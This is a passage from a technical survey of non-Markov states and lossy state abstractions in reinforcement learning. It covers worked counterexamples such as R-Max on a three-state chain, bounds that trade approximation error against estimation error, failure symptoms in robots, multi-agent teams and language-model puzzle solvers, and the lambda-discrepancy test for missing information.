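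The lost reward can also increase suddenly. Abel computed the optimal values for several small problems, merged states whose values differed by at most ε, and measured how well the resulting policies performed. In a simulated taxi task, setting ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without lowering the policy's value, but larger settings lowered it sharply. Abel attributes this drop to the task's single goal, because the agent receives no reward once the abstraction loses information needed to reach it. In randomly generated MDPs, which have many nearly optimal policies, value declined smoothly.

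### A chain of three states

The best-known counterexample concerns R-Max, an optimistic exploration algorithm. R-Max assumes that an action earns the highest possible reward in a state until it has tried the action there m times, and then uses the observed rewards and transition frequencies instead. When the state is Markov, R-Max is PAC-MDP (Strehl, Li and Littman, *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*). This means that, with high probability, its policy is close to optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps.

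Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an abstraction can destroy this guarantee. In their example, which Abel's thesis describes in detail, a first, middle and last state form a chain. The agent starts in the first state and can move left, move right or stay where it is (loop). Moving left from the first state also leaves it there. Looping earns 0.001 in the first and middle states and much more in the last, and moving earns nothing.

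With γ = 0.95, Abel's action values imply a reward of about 0.05 for looping in the last state, so looping there forever is worth 1. The best policy moves right twice and then loops, which is worth 0.95², or about 0.90, from the start.

The optimal action values of the first and middle states differ by at most 0.0475, so an abstraction with a tolerance of 0.1 can merge them. The last state's values differ from the first's by about 0.14, so it stays separate. An agent that can't tell the two merged states apart can still behave optimally by moving right in both and looping in the last state, so the abstraction itself loses no reward.

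R-Max nevertheless fails if it breaks ties by taking the three actions in rotation:

1. It moves left and stays in the first state.
2. It moves right and reaches the middle state.
3. It loops in the middle state and earns 0.001.
4. It moves left, back to the first state, and the rotation continues with another move right.

Every move right starts from the first state, so the agent never reaches the last one. After m rounds, R-Max estimates that moving right never leaves the merged state. Looping then appears to be the best action, so the agent loops forever and gets a return of 0.02. Every later step is a mistake, so the number of mistakes grows without limit.

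The order of the rotation makes no difference, because the agent always moves left once between one move right and the next. But an agent that broke ties at random would sometimes move right twice in a row and would probably find the last state.

Abel also ran R-Max and Delayed Q-learning, another PAC-MDP algorithm, with and without an abstraction. Each agent had 250 steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs. With the abstraction, R-Max did not get close to a good policy. Abel leaves open whether Delayed Q-learning keeps its guarantee. The stated tolerance is 0.01, too small to merge states whose values differ by 0.0475, so the experiment must have used a different tolerance or different rewards from the worked example.

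The chain does not contradict the bound for similar optimal values. With ε = 0.0475 and γ = 0.95, that bound is 38, while the agent can lose at most 1. The bound is 2γ/(1 − γ) for this chain, so it exceeds 1 whenever γ is above one third. The tolerance of 0.0475 is large compared with (1 − γ)², which is 0.0025.

### Planning with a model and learning through an abstraction

A planner with an averaged model would have solved the chain. If the first and middle states have equal weights, moving right from the merged state leads to the last state half the time. Moving right is then worth about 0.905 in the model, while looping forever in the merged state is worth 0.02. The planner would choose to move right as long as the middle state had a weight of more than about 0.1%.

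In R-Max's data, the middle state has a positive weight for moving left and for looping, but a weight of zero for moving right. The weights differ between actions because R-Max chooses actions based on its record of past tries, and that record is correlated with R-Max's position in the chain. A fixed averaged model with the same weights for every action could not produce such data. If R-Max were run in the equal-weight model instead, each move right would have an even chance of reaching the last state, so the chance of ten failures in a row would be less than one in a thousand.

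Abel proves more generally that running a learner on an abstract MDP can produce different behaviour from running it in the real environment and showing it only abstract states. In a blog post also titled *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2018) explains that this happens because the averaged model depends on the policy, which changes as the agent learns.

A planning bound does carry over to learning if the behaviour policy is fixed. Q-learning then solves an averaged model, and Sinha and Mahajan apply the approximate-information-state bound to that model, with errors ε and δ that depend on the behaviour policy. But their result covers only the limit of infinite data, whereas R-Max's guarantee concerns how many mistakes it makes while learning.

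### Why the samples are not independent

To extend R-Max's guarantee to abstract states, we need to know how much data gives an accurate model. The usual answer assumes independent samples. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) show in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an abstraction can break this assumption even when the agent has only one action.

In the paper's example, abstract state A covers ground states 1 and 2. From state 1, the agent goes to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. From state 2, the probabilities are reversed. B always leads to state 1, and C always leads to state 2.

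Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and records where it goes each time it leaves A. The first record is B with probability 0.6. The second is B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two were independent, both would be B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The true probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because after going to B the first time, the agent starts from state 1 again.

Concentration inequalities bound how far the average of n samples is likely to be from its expected value. They typically require the samples to be independent. When samples are dependent, their errors can reinforce one another instead of tending to cancel. In an extreme case, a hidden coin toss at the start determines every later sample, so a thousand samples provide no more information about the coin than one does. Starre and colleagues conclude that existing proofs for algorithms that learn a model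 do not apply when the agent sees only abstract states.

The repair is to compare each sample with its expected value given the ground state that produced it. Suppose the agent is in state 1 when it leaves A. It goes to B with probability 0.6 whatever happened before, so the difference between the outcome (1 for B and 0 for C) and 0.6 averages zero. Such differences form a martingale difference sequence, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far their sum is likely to drift from zero, even if they are not independent.

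For N abstract states, the standard inequality limits the probability of a total error of at least ε to (2ᴺ − 2)exp(−nε²/2). The version by Starre and colleagues gives 2ᴺ exp(−nε²/8). With three abstract states, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, dependence raises the required number of samples for each state and action about fourfold, from about 960 to about 4,060.

However, the estimated model approaches an average whose weights are the shares of visits that actually began in each ground state. These weights can vary from one run to the next, and in the chain they gave an accurate record of a misleading set of moves. Starre and colleagues therefore also require approximate model-irrelevance, which ensures that all weights give nearly the same model. They prove that R-Max then comes within 3g + 2ε of the best achievable return with high probability, where ε is now the accuracy the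 designer asks for and

g = Tη_R + ½T(T − 1)η_T N.

Here T is the number of steps an optimal policy needs for its average return to settle, and η_R and η_T are the tolerances for rewards and for each transition probability. The time this takes is polynomial in the number of abstract states and does not depend on the number of ground states. The proof assumes that rewards are deterministic and that every stationary policy keeps visiting every state.

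With T = 10, ten abstract states and tolerances of 0.001, the penalty 3g is 1.38, compared with a maximum total reward of 10. With tolerances of 0.01, the penalty is 13.8, which exceeds that maximum, so the guarantee gives no useful bound. The same is true for the chain, because moving right reaches the last state with probability 0 from one merged state and 1 from the other.

Kandemir and Çelikok obtain a similar result for newer algorithms that explore by optimism. The total loss over K episodes has two parts. One comes from learning and grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The other is proportional to K and to the abstraction's error. The agent does not need to be given that error in advance, but in the worst case no agent that acts through the abstraction can avoid the loss this error causes.

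### Prediction error and the number of merged states

In the bounds, a loss of information is small if it causes little prediction error. The chain and the two-state problem each merge only one pair of states, but each merger removes information essential for prediction. In the two-state problem with R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the averaged model for a coin-tossing agent predicts a reward of 0 when the expected reward given the history is 1 or −1. So ε = 1, and the approximate-information-state bound is 20. An agent that then repeats one action forever can get a return of −10 instead of 10, a loss equal to the bound.

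By contrast, merging many states can be harmless. In one of Abel's gridworlds, an extra action repaints every cell in one of four colours. The colour affects neither rewards nor movement, so ignoring it merges states in groups of four without making any useful prediction worse. Q-learning received more reward on average with abstractions that Abel's method had computed from sample tasks than without them.

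In another gridworld, with four rooms and no colours, the same method cut the number of states from about 200 to about 150 and made almost no difference to Delayed Q-learning. But a hand-made abstraction with one state per room ruined learning. An agent that knows only which room it is in cannot predict whether its next step will take it through a door.

A worst-case prediction error therefore limits the loss of reward if it is small compared with (1 − γ)², but merging only a few states does not guarantee a small loss. Sinha and Mahajan describe experiments that added a training loss for errors in predicting the reward and the next agent state. This significantly improved recurrent Q-learning and actor-critic agents in the larger gridworlds tested, but brought no measurable improvement to actor-critic agents that could use the hidden state during training.

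### When a coarse abstraction is the better choice

The comparison so far has been with an agent that already knows the best policy for the full state. A real learner with little data may do worse with a detailed state than with a coarse one, because it has too few samples of each detailed state. Jiang and colleagues make this trade-off explicit. For an agent that plans with a model estimated from a fixed dataset, they prove that with probability at least 1 − p the loss is at most

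2/(1 − γ)² × (approximation error + estimation error).

With rewards between 0 and 1, the two errors are

approximation error = ε_R + γε_T/[2(1 − γ)]

estimation error = 1/(1 − γ) × √[log(2N|𝒜|/p)/(2n)].

Here ε_R and ε_T are the abstraction's largest errors in reward and in total transition probability, N is the number of abstract states, and n is the smallest number of samples for any abstract state-action pair. A coarser abstraction usually has a larger approximation error but more samples per state.

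For example, suppose there are two actions, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05. A fine abstraction has 1,000 states and no approximation error, while a coarse one has ten states, with ε_R = 0.05 and ε_T = 0.1. Spreading 20,000 samples evenly gives the fine abstraction ten samples for each state-action pair and the coarse one 1,000. The two errors then add up to 7.5 for the fine abstraction and 1.1 for the coarse one. The fine abstraction has the smaller total error only after nearly four million samples.

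These figures are useful only for ranking the abstractions, because multiplying them by 2/(1 − γ)², which is 200, gives two bounds that are both far above the highest possible return of 10.

In practice, the designer does not know the approximation errors. Jiang and colleagues therefore test whether the data justify the finer abstraction. They learn action values with the coarse abstraction, then apply one Bellman update using the model estimated with the fine one. If any value changes by at least twice the fine abstraction's estimation error, they choose the fine abstraction; otherwise they keep the coarse one. The resulting bound is worse than the better abstraction's bound by at most a factor proportional to 1/(1 − γ), even if neither abstraction is exact.

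The basic test applies only when the fine abstraction is formed by splitting states of the coarse one. Its proof also assumes independent samples, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an exploring agent's data would not be strictly independent. The guarantee therefore suits an existing dataset of independent samples better than an agent that must choose its abstraction while it explores.

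## How the failure appears in trained agents

A designer rarely knows the ground states, let alone the errors that enter these bounds, but can see how much reward the agent collects and whether that changes with its inputs, data or surroundings. A non-Markov state can cause a return that levels off too low, a policy that keeps changing, a result that depends on how the agent explored, or a skill that fails when other agents behave differently. Each of these symptoms can also have other causes.

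### A ceiling on the return

If merged ground states require different actions, a memoryless agent will choose the wrong action in some of them no matter how long it trains. Its return levels off below that of an agent that can tell the states apart. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this gap to select test environments. They call an environment memory-improvable if an agent gets a higher return when its input contains more of the state, with the learning algorithm and network size kept roughly the same.

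When an agent is compared with one that gets richer input, the choice of that input matters. In one version of Battleship, the agent fires at a grid that hides four ships and sees only whether its last shot hit. An agent that could see the ships would never miss, but no amount of memory provides that information. A fairer comparison is with an agent that sees a record of all its hits and misses. That record is a Markov state because earlier observations add nothing to it.

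Tao and colleagues tested three learners with memory on a suite of tasks ranging from the T-maze to simulated robots seen through a camera. One used a recurrent network, one added the lambda discrepancy as a training loss, and one used a transformer, a network that processes a fixed window of past inputs. Over 30 random seeds, all three earned more return than an agent that saw only the current observation but less than an agent given more state information, so memory recovered only part of the lost return.

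### Velocity, deadlines and delays

The best-known cause of a performance ceiling is giving the agent a single image of something that moves. A still frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. Since Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues' 2015 work on Atari games, researchers have usually stacked the last four frames and treated the result as fully observable. Also in 2015, Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone studied recurrent Q-networks, which can carry information between frames. Tao and colleagues report that different algorithms do better in different games, a much more complicated result than the expected advantage of agents with more of the state over agents that see single frames.

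A short memory is also enough for a robot that senses position but not velocity, because it can estimate its velocity from the difference between two successive positions. A robot that senses only velocity has a harder problem. It has to add up all its movements since the start to work out where it is, and a window of k steps gives only the change in position over those steps.

A missing deadline is harder to notice because every image can be complete. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or walk five steps to a prize of 1.5. The episode may end before it arrives, and its state does not include the time remaining. If it has enough time on 60% of its visits to this choice, walking is worth 0.9 on average, so it always takes the 1. If the data come from a behaviour policy that reaches the choice earlier and has enough time on 80% of visits, walking is worth 1.2, so the agent always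 walks. An agent that knew the time remaining would average 1.3 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

Adding the remaining time to the state solves this problem when the deadline is part of the task. If the designer cuts episodes short only for convenience, the learner should instead keep the term γV(sₜ₊₁) in its last update, because the task would have continued.

Delayed observations also hide part of the current state. Suppose observations in the three-state MDP from the first section arrive one step late. An agent that sees start is already in good or bad, and its expected reward for leaving is 0.8 if its last action was left and 0.2 if it was right. In general, if observations and rewards arrive d steps late, the latest observation and the d actions taken since then form a Markov state. With two actions and a delay of ten steps, this multiplies the number of states by 1,024.

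### Changing policies and dependence on the data

Oscillation can be invisible in a plot of returns. In the two-state problem of Singh and colleagues, the greedy learner earned the same average reward in both phases of its cycle. Its learning curve would be flat, and a designer would think the agent had reached its performance limit unless they also recorded how often it took each action. When returns do swing, averaging them over random seeds can hide the oscillation, because different runs may be at different points in the cycle.

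Noisy returns alone can produce a jagged learning curve, as they did for Kar and colleagues' policy-gradient agents, so a jagged curve does not prove oscillation.

The deadline example shows how exploration can determine which policy an agent learns. Sinha and colleagues measured a large effect of this kind with periodic Q-learning. When tabular Q-learning runs on a Markov state, its limit does not depend on how the agent explores, as long as it keeps exploring. If different ways of exploring still lead to different results as the agent gets more data, that suggests the state is not Markov.

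When an agent uses a neural network, low returns are weaker evidence that its state is missing information, because training settings also affect returns. Tao and colleagues trained agents in a maze with either 64 or 256 copies of the environment running in parallel, keeping the total number of steps the same. Using more copies meant larger batches and fewer updates, and it generally produced higher returns even though the state contained the same information in both cases.

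### Conventions that fail with new partners

When several agents learn together, each is part of the others' environment. An agent may not observe how its partners choose their actions, and may not need to as long as they behave as they did in training.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) demonstrates this with a prediction game for four agents. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts the actions of the other three. It sees only its two neighbours' previous actions, and all four agents share a reward for correct predictions. Some agents had recurrent networks and others had feed-forward networks, which have no memory. "Blind" versions of both received no observations. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules.

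| Agents | Score with training partners | Score after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents could score so well because the group had settled on simple patterns of action. While every agent followed the pattern, observations could add little to prediction. A state that looks Markov under such a pattern may stop being Markov when the agents act differently, which is why Szepesvári requires the property to hold however the agent chooses its actions.

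Tessera and colleagues also measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The agents' actions shared little information with either their observations or their recurrent memory. This shows that the agents made little use of these inputs, but they may still have been able to use them. If an agent always takes the same action, for example, its actions share no information with any input, whether or not it could use that input.

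A second experiment shows that the recurrent agents were able to learn to predict their partners. The researchers trained new agents with two partners that cycled through their actions from a random starting point, repeating each one for a fixed number of steps. No convention could work with these partners. Recurrent agents predicted them best, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. Mutual information rose for both observations and memory.

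Standard multi-agent benchmarks don't always require this ability. In two-player Hanabi, a card game, feed-forward agents matched recurrent ones, though the agents could see the whole discard pile and so had less to remember. On robots whose body parts are controlled by separate agents, feed-forward networks did better than recurrent ones, and blind agents still earned substantial returns in some configurations. Recurrent agents had a large advantage only in SMAX, a combat game with random starting positions and limited vision. A high score in training is therefore weak evidence that a team has learned a Markov state.

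### Skills that lose value in a new task

Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which an abstraction misleads an agent that reuses a skill. Their abstraction describes a state by the expected results of every fixed sequence of actions. States from different tasks share an abstract state if their expected results match, so that a policy learned in one task can run in another.

In the first task, action b earns 1 immediately, while action a leads to a state where either action earns 1. Both choices are optimal, so the agent may learn to take b. In the second task, b also earns 1, but a leads at random to one of two states. The agent can earn 2 in either state, but the action that earns it differs between them. Any fixed sequence that starts with a earns 1 on average, so the predictions are the same in both tasks. An agent that observes which state it has reached before choosing its next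 action can earn 2 every time, but the transferred skill takes b and earns 1.

The predictions omit what the agent will be able to observe before its second choice. Vereecken and colleagues call the case pathological, and they prove that it can't arise when a fixed plan does as well as a policy that reacts to each state, as it does in every deterministic task. But it illustrates a general risk that a learned encoder will lose a distinction the policy needs because the training objective doesn't require it. We have seen this with bisimulation losses when every observed reward is zero, and with the inverse-model loss in the gridworld with merged columns.

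### Robots that have to remember

Most of the newest evidence on memory comes from robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. These robots don't bootstrap values, so they avoid the convergence problems of Q-learning. Their performance can still be limited if the current camera view doesn't determine the right action.

*RMBench* (2026) is a set of nine simulated manipulation tasks that require memory. On its block-rearranging task, *Analytic Concept-Centric Memory for Agentic Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports success rates of 0% and 13% for two policies that act on the current view, and 20% to 95% for five policies with memory. The wide range suggests that having some memory matters less than what the memory holds and how the policy uses it. In the original *RMBench* experiments, the benefit of a memory component depended on whether the policy already had the same information elsewhere.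 The main bottleneck was recognising when a subtask was finished.

Progress on such tasks has been fast. *AgentMem* (2026) lists the best results available by November 2026, including 94.0% on RMBench, 92.13% on a similar benchmark, RoboMME, and 98.89% on the memory tasks of a third, RoboDojo. Different methods achieved these scores, and none has reported results for all four benchmarks that *AgentMem* covers.

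The benchmarks also differ in what information they hide from the robot. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) classifies tasks by the missing variable, such as how many times the robot has repeated an action or what the scene looked like earlier. *Remember what you did?* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks consist almost entirely of slow pick-and-place tasks, in which the robot must remember what it saw or handled. It adds tasks that depend on the robot's own past physical actions.

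Mobile robots do much worse. *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (Volovikov, Nurtayev et al., 2026) tested six policies in a simulated kitchen, where the robot has no map and loses sight of things as it turns or drives away. In one task, it must close a drawer, carry an apple to a plate at the far end of the counter and then reopen the same drawer. Each policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations per task and was tested on 100 episodes per task. The best policy with memory, HAMLET, succeeded in 10.7% of episodes on average, compared with 1.8% for a memoryless control. All six policies failed every episode on three of the six tasks. The tasks are feasible, since the scripted planners that produced the demonstrations succeeded about 85% of the time.

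Memory may not explain the whole difference between HAMLET and the control. HAMLET uses a different base model, and Volovikov and colleagues note that it was also better at grasping objects and opening cabinets. Two other memory policies, built on the same base model as the control, averaged 3.2% and 1.8%.

The failures also had mixed causes. When the robot had to cook a vegetable it had seen in a picture, policies often picked whichever vegetable was easiest to see at that moment, as we would expect of policies that rely on the current view. In the drawer task, HAMLET mostly chose the bottom drawer, regardless of which drawer had been open. If all four drawers were equally likely, this choice would be right about a quarter of the time. But HAMLET failed all 100 episodes, so it must also have had trouble carrying out the task.

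### A complete history that is hard to use

A language model that solves a puzzle move by move usually receives the starting position and all its moves so far. In a deterministic puzzle, these determine the current board, so no information is missing. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, tested whether a model learns better when given only the current board.

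The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and three puzzles: sudoku, the box-pushing game Sokoban, and Futoshiki, a number grid with inequality signs. Each model was trained briefly on examples, then by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. During reinforcement learning the environment supplied the true board, and at test time a separate model predicted it. A third version received every board and every move. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over 128 attempts at each puzzle.

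| Model | Input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Start and moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | All boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Start and moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Current board | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

Adding the boards to the history gives the model no new information, since it could have worked them out from the starting board and the moves, but it helps because the model no longer has to. Removing the old boards and moves then helps again, because the model doesn't have to learn that they are irrelevant. On puzzles harder than those in training, Qwen3-4B solved 31.6% of Sokoban puzzles and 42.6% of Futoshiki puzzles when given the current board, but none of either when given the starting board and the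 moves.

A simpler experiment shows why a compact state helps. In a combination lock with ten positions and two actions, the right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A small network that saw the agent's position learned the combination within 30,000 steps. Another that saw only the agent's past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000 steps. Many action histories lead to the same position, and the second network has to learn that they are equivalent.

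Yuan and Xie prove one bound for learning from histories and another for learning from predicted states. A learner that uses histories may need enough data to cover a number of action sequences that grows exponentially with the number of steps H. A learner that uses states needs to cover only the states and actions, but prediction errors add 2H³ε to its bound, where ε is the largest probability of a wrong prediction. For 20 steps and one error in 1,000 predictions, that term is 16, while the highest possible total reward is 20. The guarantee therefore requires a very accurate state predictor, although the experiments worked well with a learned one.

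Yuan and Xie required the models to output each move without any reasoning, because a model that reasons step by step often predicts future boards in its text, which amounts to building an agent state. The gain may therefore differ in size for models that reason before they act.

The puzzle experiment also doesn't test what happens when a language-model agent summarises a long history or drops its oldest part. A puzzle board contains everything that matters for later moves, but a summary may omit a relevant fact, and the experiment doesn't measure how much that would hurt performance. It does show that discarding redundant history can improve learning, so a shorter context can help or harm depending on what it leaves out.

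### Lossy abstractions that work

Some abstractions that discard information also make learning much faster. *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch, 2026) uses logical rules written by a designer to describe states. Q-learning on these abstract states has no general guarantee of convergence, and the policy it learns may not be optimal.

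One task is to stack 20 blocks in order. The abstraction has six states, whatever the number of blocks. One state covers every situation where a partly built tower is clear on top and the next block is free to move. In the median of 20 runs, Q-learning with the abstraction succeeded in 97% of the last 500 episodes, while Q-learning on full states never succeeded. In three gridworld tasks with rooms, keys and doors, the medians were 100% with the abstraction and between 2% and 4% without it.

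The returns also stayed stable after early learning, with no visible swings in the median or the middle half of the runs. Bankosegger and colleagues acknowledge that up to a quarter of the runs could have been unstable without affecting these statistics.

The earlier theory suggests why the blocks task causes so little trouble. The abstract state just described covers towers with one to 19 blocks still to place, so its ground states have very different values, but placing the next block is the right move in all of them. Changing the weights therefore changes the state's learned value but gives the agent no reason to prefer another action.

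Much of this success came from the designer's knowledge, however. In the gridworlds, a logic program computes the shortest route through the rooms, and the abstract state describes only the next object on that route. In addition, the baseline is a table of full states, which can't generalise from one arrangement of 20 blocks to another. The results show that a good lossy abstraction can beat a table with no generalisation, but not that lossy abstractions are safe in general.

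Vereecken and colleagues found a similar benefit from using coarse states in skills. Their agent uses the full state to choose between ordinary actions and learned skills, but each skill uses only the predicted results of the next k actions. A short horizon loses information. In a family of small gridworlds, six-step predictions distinguished 370 abstract states, while three-step predictions distinguished only 217.

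In a crafting game with 100 tasks, agents with skills learned faster than an agent without them at every horizon from 1 to 4, and a horizon of 3 worked best. The researchers suspect that a horizon of 4 created too many distinct states for the available demonstrations, which is the trade-off between approximation and estimation error from the previous section. In a second game, skills made no difference in tasks with two rooms, but with five rooms only the agents with these skills earned a positive return on average. In both games, the researchers assumed perfect predictions and did not count the time spent learning the original tasks.

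### Finding the cause of a low return

To test whether missing information causes an agent's failure, we can give the same learner a richer state and keep everything else the same, including the type of network. Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents that saw only the positions of two simulated robots, Ant and Walker, did better than memoryless agents that saw the full state. The recurrent agents saw less of the state, so the type of network must have mattered. A fair test would give the full-state agent a recurrent network too.

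Poor optimisation can also limit returns in a way that looks like a limit imposed by the state. On a version of Walker where the agent observes only velocities, widening the network from 32 to 64 units and then to 256 raised returns each time, though the second gain was smaller. If a wider network or larger batches close the gap, the state was not the limiting factor.

If even an agent with a good state fails, weak exploration is the more likely cause. Tao and colleagues left out one of their mazes because its rewards were so hard to find that it could not usefully test memory.

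Yuan and Xie also removed most of the difficulty of exploration (finding rewards) and credit assignment (tracing rewards to the right moves) by telling the learner how much worse each move was than the best one. Qwen3-4B then solved 54.8% of Futoshiki puzzles when given the starting board and the moves so far, and 64.8% when given the current board. The gap fell from 75 points to ten, so most of it probably came from exploration and credit assignment, though the comparison is not exact because the assisted models also skipped the initial training on examples. For Qwen2.5-3B on sudoku, the corresponding scores were 28.9% and 83.4%, so much of that gap came from the difficulty of using the history.

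A state can also be Markov but badly encoded, as in the experiment by Allen and colleagues with relabelled grid positions. Giving the agent the same information in another form tests for this. If the return rises, missing information was not the problem. Yuan and Xie saw such a rise when they added boards to a history that already determined them.

The most direct way to check whether a robot failed because of memory is to leave the cue in view. If the robot then succeeds, memory caused the original failure. If it still fails, the problem is in perception or movement. Volovikov and colleagues mention that MIKASA-Robo-VLA, a related tabletop benchmark, includes such controls. Running them in the kitchen would show how many of the failures in the drawer task came from forgetting the drawer.

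## Detecting a non-Markov state from the agent's own data

The controls in the previous section work only if the designer knows what the agent is missing and can supply it. Often the designer has only the agent's own record of observations, actions and rewards. The usual summary of that record is a return curve. However, as Mysore (2026) points out in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with non-Markov observations can produce the same curve as one that rarely finds a reward or whose network fits values badly.

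### Why return curves mislead

Missing information can lower the return by ruling out good policies or by stopping the agent from learning a good policy that its state allows. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) measures both effects in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The agent observes and controls one number, v, and receives a penalty that grows with the squares of v and its control signal. A second number, which the agent never observes, pushes v up and down.

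The best memoryless policy has a cost only 10.4% higher than the best policy with unlimited memory. But an actor-critic learner, which improves a policy (the actor) using learned values (the critic), can move away from that memoryless policy. If the critic uses TD(0), the average update moves the policy away from the memoryless optimum and reaches zero only at a policy with a 35% higher cost.

The critic's values cause this drift. They are a quadratic function of v, which is the right shape, but TD(0) gives them a curvature of 16.7 instead of 1.11. The hidden number keeps restoring the movement that the control removes, so a large v stays large, and TD(0) assigns the whole resulting penalty to v.

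One check is to give the agent more history and see whether its return improves. Gözel tried this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic algorithm. Some agents received the last 32 observations, which contain enough information to estimate the hidden number. At λ = 0.9, the median cost was 0.317 with this history and 0.318 without it. The best memoryless policy has a cost of 0.220. At λ = 0.99, the median cost fell to 0.227 with the history and 0.234 without it. A designer who compared returns only at λ = 0.9 would wrongly conclude that the agent was missing no information.

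### The λ-discrepancy

With a Markov state and a table of values, TD(λ) converges to the same values for every λ. If the values differ, the state is not Markov. The 2024 paper by Allen and colleagues turns this into a measurement, the λ-discrepancy:

Λ = √E[(Q₁(z, a) − Q₂(z, a))²]

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the action values that TD(λ) reaches with two different settings of λ, and the average is over the observations and actions that occur under the agent's policy. The agent can estimate Λ without knowing anything about the hidden states.

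The paper's main example is a T-maze with five identical corridor cells, in which a blue signal means the goal is up and a red signal means it is down. The correct turn earns 4 and the wrong one earns −0.1. If the agent always turns up and rewards are not discounted, Monte Carlo evaluation gives blue a value of 4 and red a value of −0.1. TD(0) gives both signals a value of 1.95, because both lead to the same corridor observation, whose value is the average of the two outcomes.

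The two methods therefore differ by 2.05 when the agent sees a signal, and they agree in the corridor and at the junction, where it has to remember the signal. Only one of the seven steps in an episode has a gap, so Λ = 2.05/√7, or about 0.77. With 100 cells in the corridor, Λ would be only 0.20, although the agent would need its memory just as much. Allen and colleagues gave every observation equal weight when they used Λ to design a memory for the T-maze, because weighting observations by how often they occur gave less consistent results.

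### What the theorem guarantees

Allen and colleagues prove that the λ-discrepancy is zero for every policy if the observations are Markov, and that if even one memoryless policy has a non-zero discrepancy, then almost all of them do. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy drawn at random has zero probability of being one. The proof uses the fact that the values are analytic functions of the policy's action probabilities. An analytic function is a kind of smooth function that is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere.

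The T-maze has such an exception. If the agent turns up with probability p, the gap at each signal is 2.05 × |2p − 1|. It disappears at p = 0.5, where the signal no longer predicts the agent's return. At p = 0.51 it is 0.04, which the theorem counts as non-zero but which sampling error could easily hide. (With discounting, the corridor would add a gap of its own, because its cells look alike but lie at different distances from the reward.)

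In some environments with merged states, the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Some of these cases are harmless because the observations are still Markov, as in the earlier example where a coin toss chose between s₁ and s₂.

Allen and colleagues constructed an environment, Parity Check, in which comparing Monte Carlo and TD(0) value estimates fails to detect a non-Markov state. The agent sees two colours in turn and then chooses up or down. Up is the better choice only if the colours belong to the same family, such as red and pink. An agent that remembers both colours can always choose correctly. Without memory, every observation has an expected return of zero under every policy, so the two estimates agree exactly.

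Such cases seem to be rare. A discrepancy appears if the designer changes the starting probabilities, adds an action that keeps the agent in place, or adds almost any one-bit memory with a randomly chosen update rule. Adding memory is therefore an easy second check, because it would not create a discrepancy if the state were already Markov.

### An agent with two value networks

A discrepancy shows that the agent needs memory but not what it should remember. Allen and colleagues therefore use it to train the memory. Their agent is a version of PPO with a recurrent network, whose memory feeds the policy and two value networks. The value networks learn V₁ and V₂ with different settings of λ, and the loss for this part of the agent is

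β(V₁ − V₂)² + (1 − β)(L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the usual losses for learning each set of values and β sets the balance. Training adjusts the recurrent network too, so it favours a memory that brings the two estimates together.

The experiments covered Battleship, a version of PacMan in which the agent senses only its immediate surroundings, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to find valuable rocks. Over 30 seeds, the agent with the extra loss learned faster and reached higher returns than ordinary recurrent PPO on all four tasks. In the larger RockSample, the ordinary agent learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. On small classic POMDPs, the extra loss made no difference because the ordinary agent was already close to optimal.

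Some of the gain may come from tuning, since the researchers searched up to 400 combinations of settings for their agent but only 20 for ordinary recurrent PPO. But the larger search included agents with two value networks and no discrepancy loss (β = 0) and never selected one, which suggests that the loss itself helped.

The network compares state values, whereas the definition of Λ uses action values, so the network can miss a non-Markov state. In the two-state problem of Singh and colleagues, suppose the agent takes A with probability 0.9, with R = 1 and γ = 0.9. On long-run data, TD(0) and Monte Carlo evaluation give the single observation the same value. But their action values differ, with B better than A by 1.6 under TD(0) and by 3.04 under Monte Carlo evaluation. A designer testing for a non-Markov state should therefore compare action values.

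### Testing whether history improves prediction

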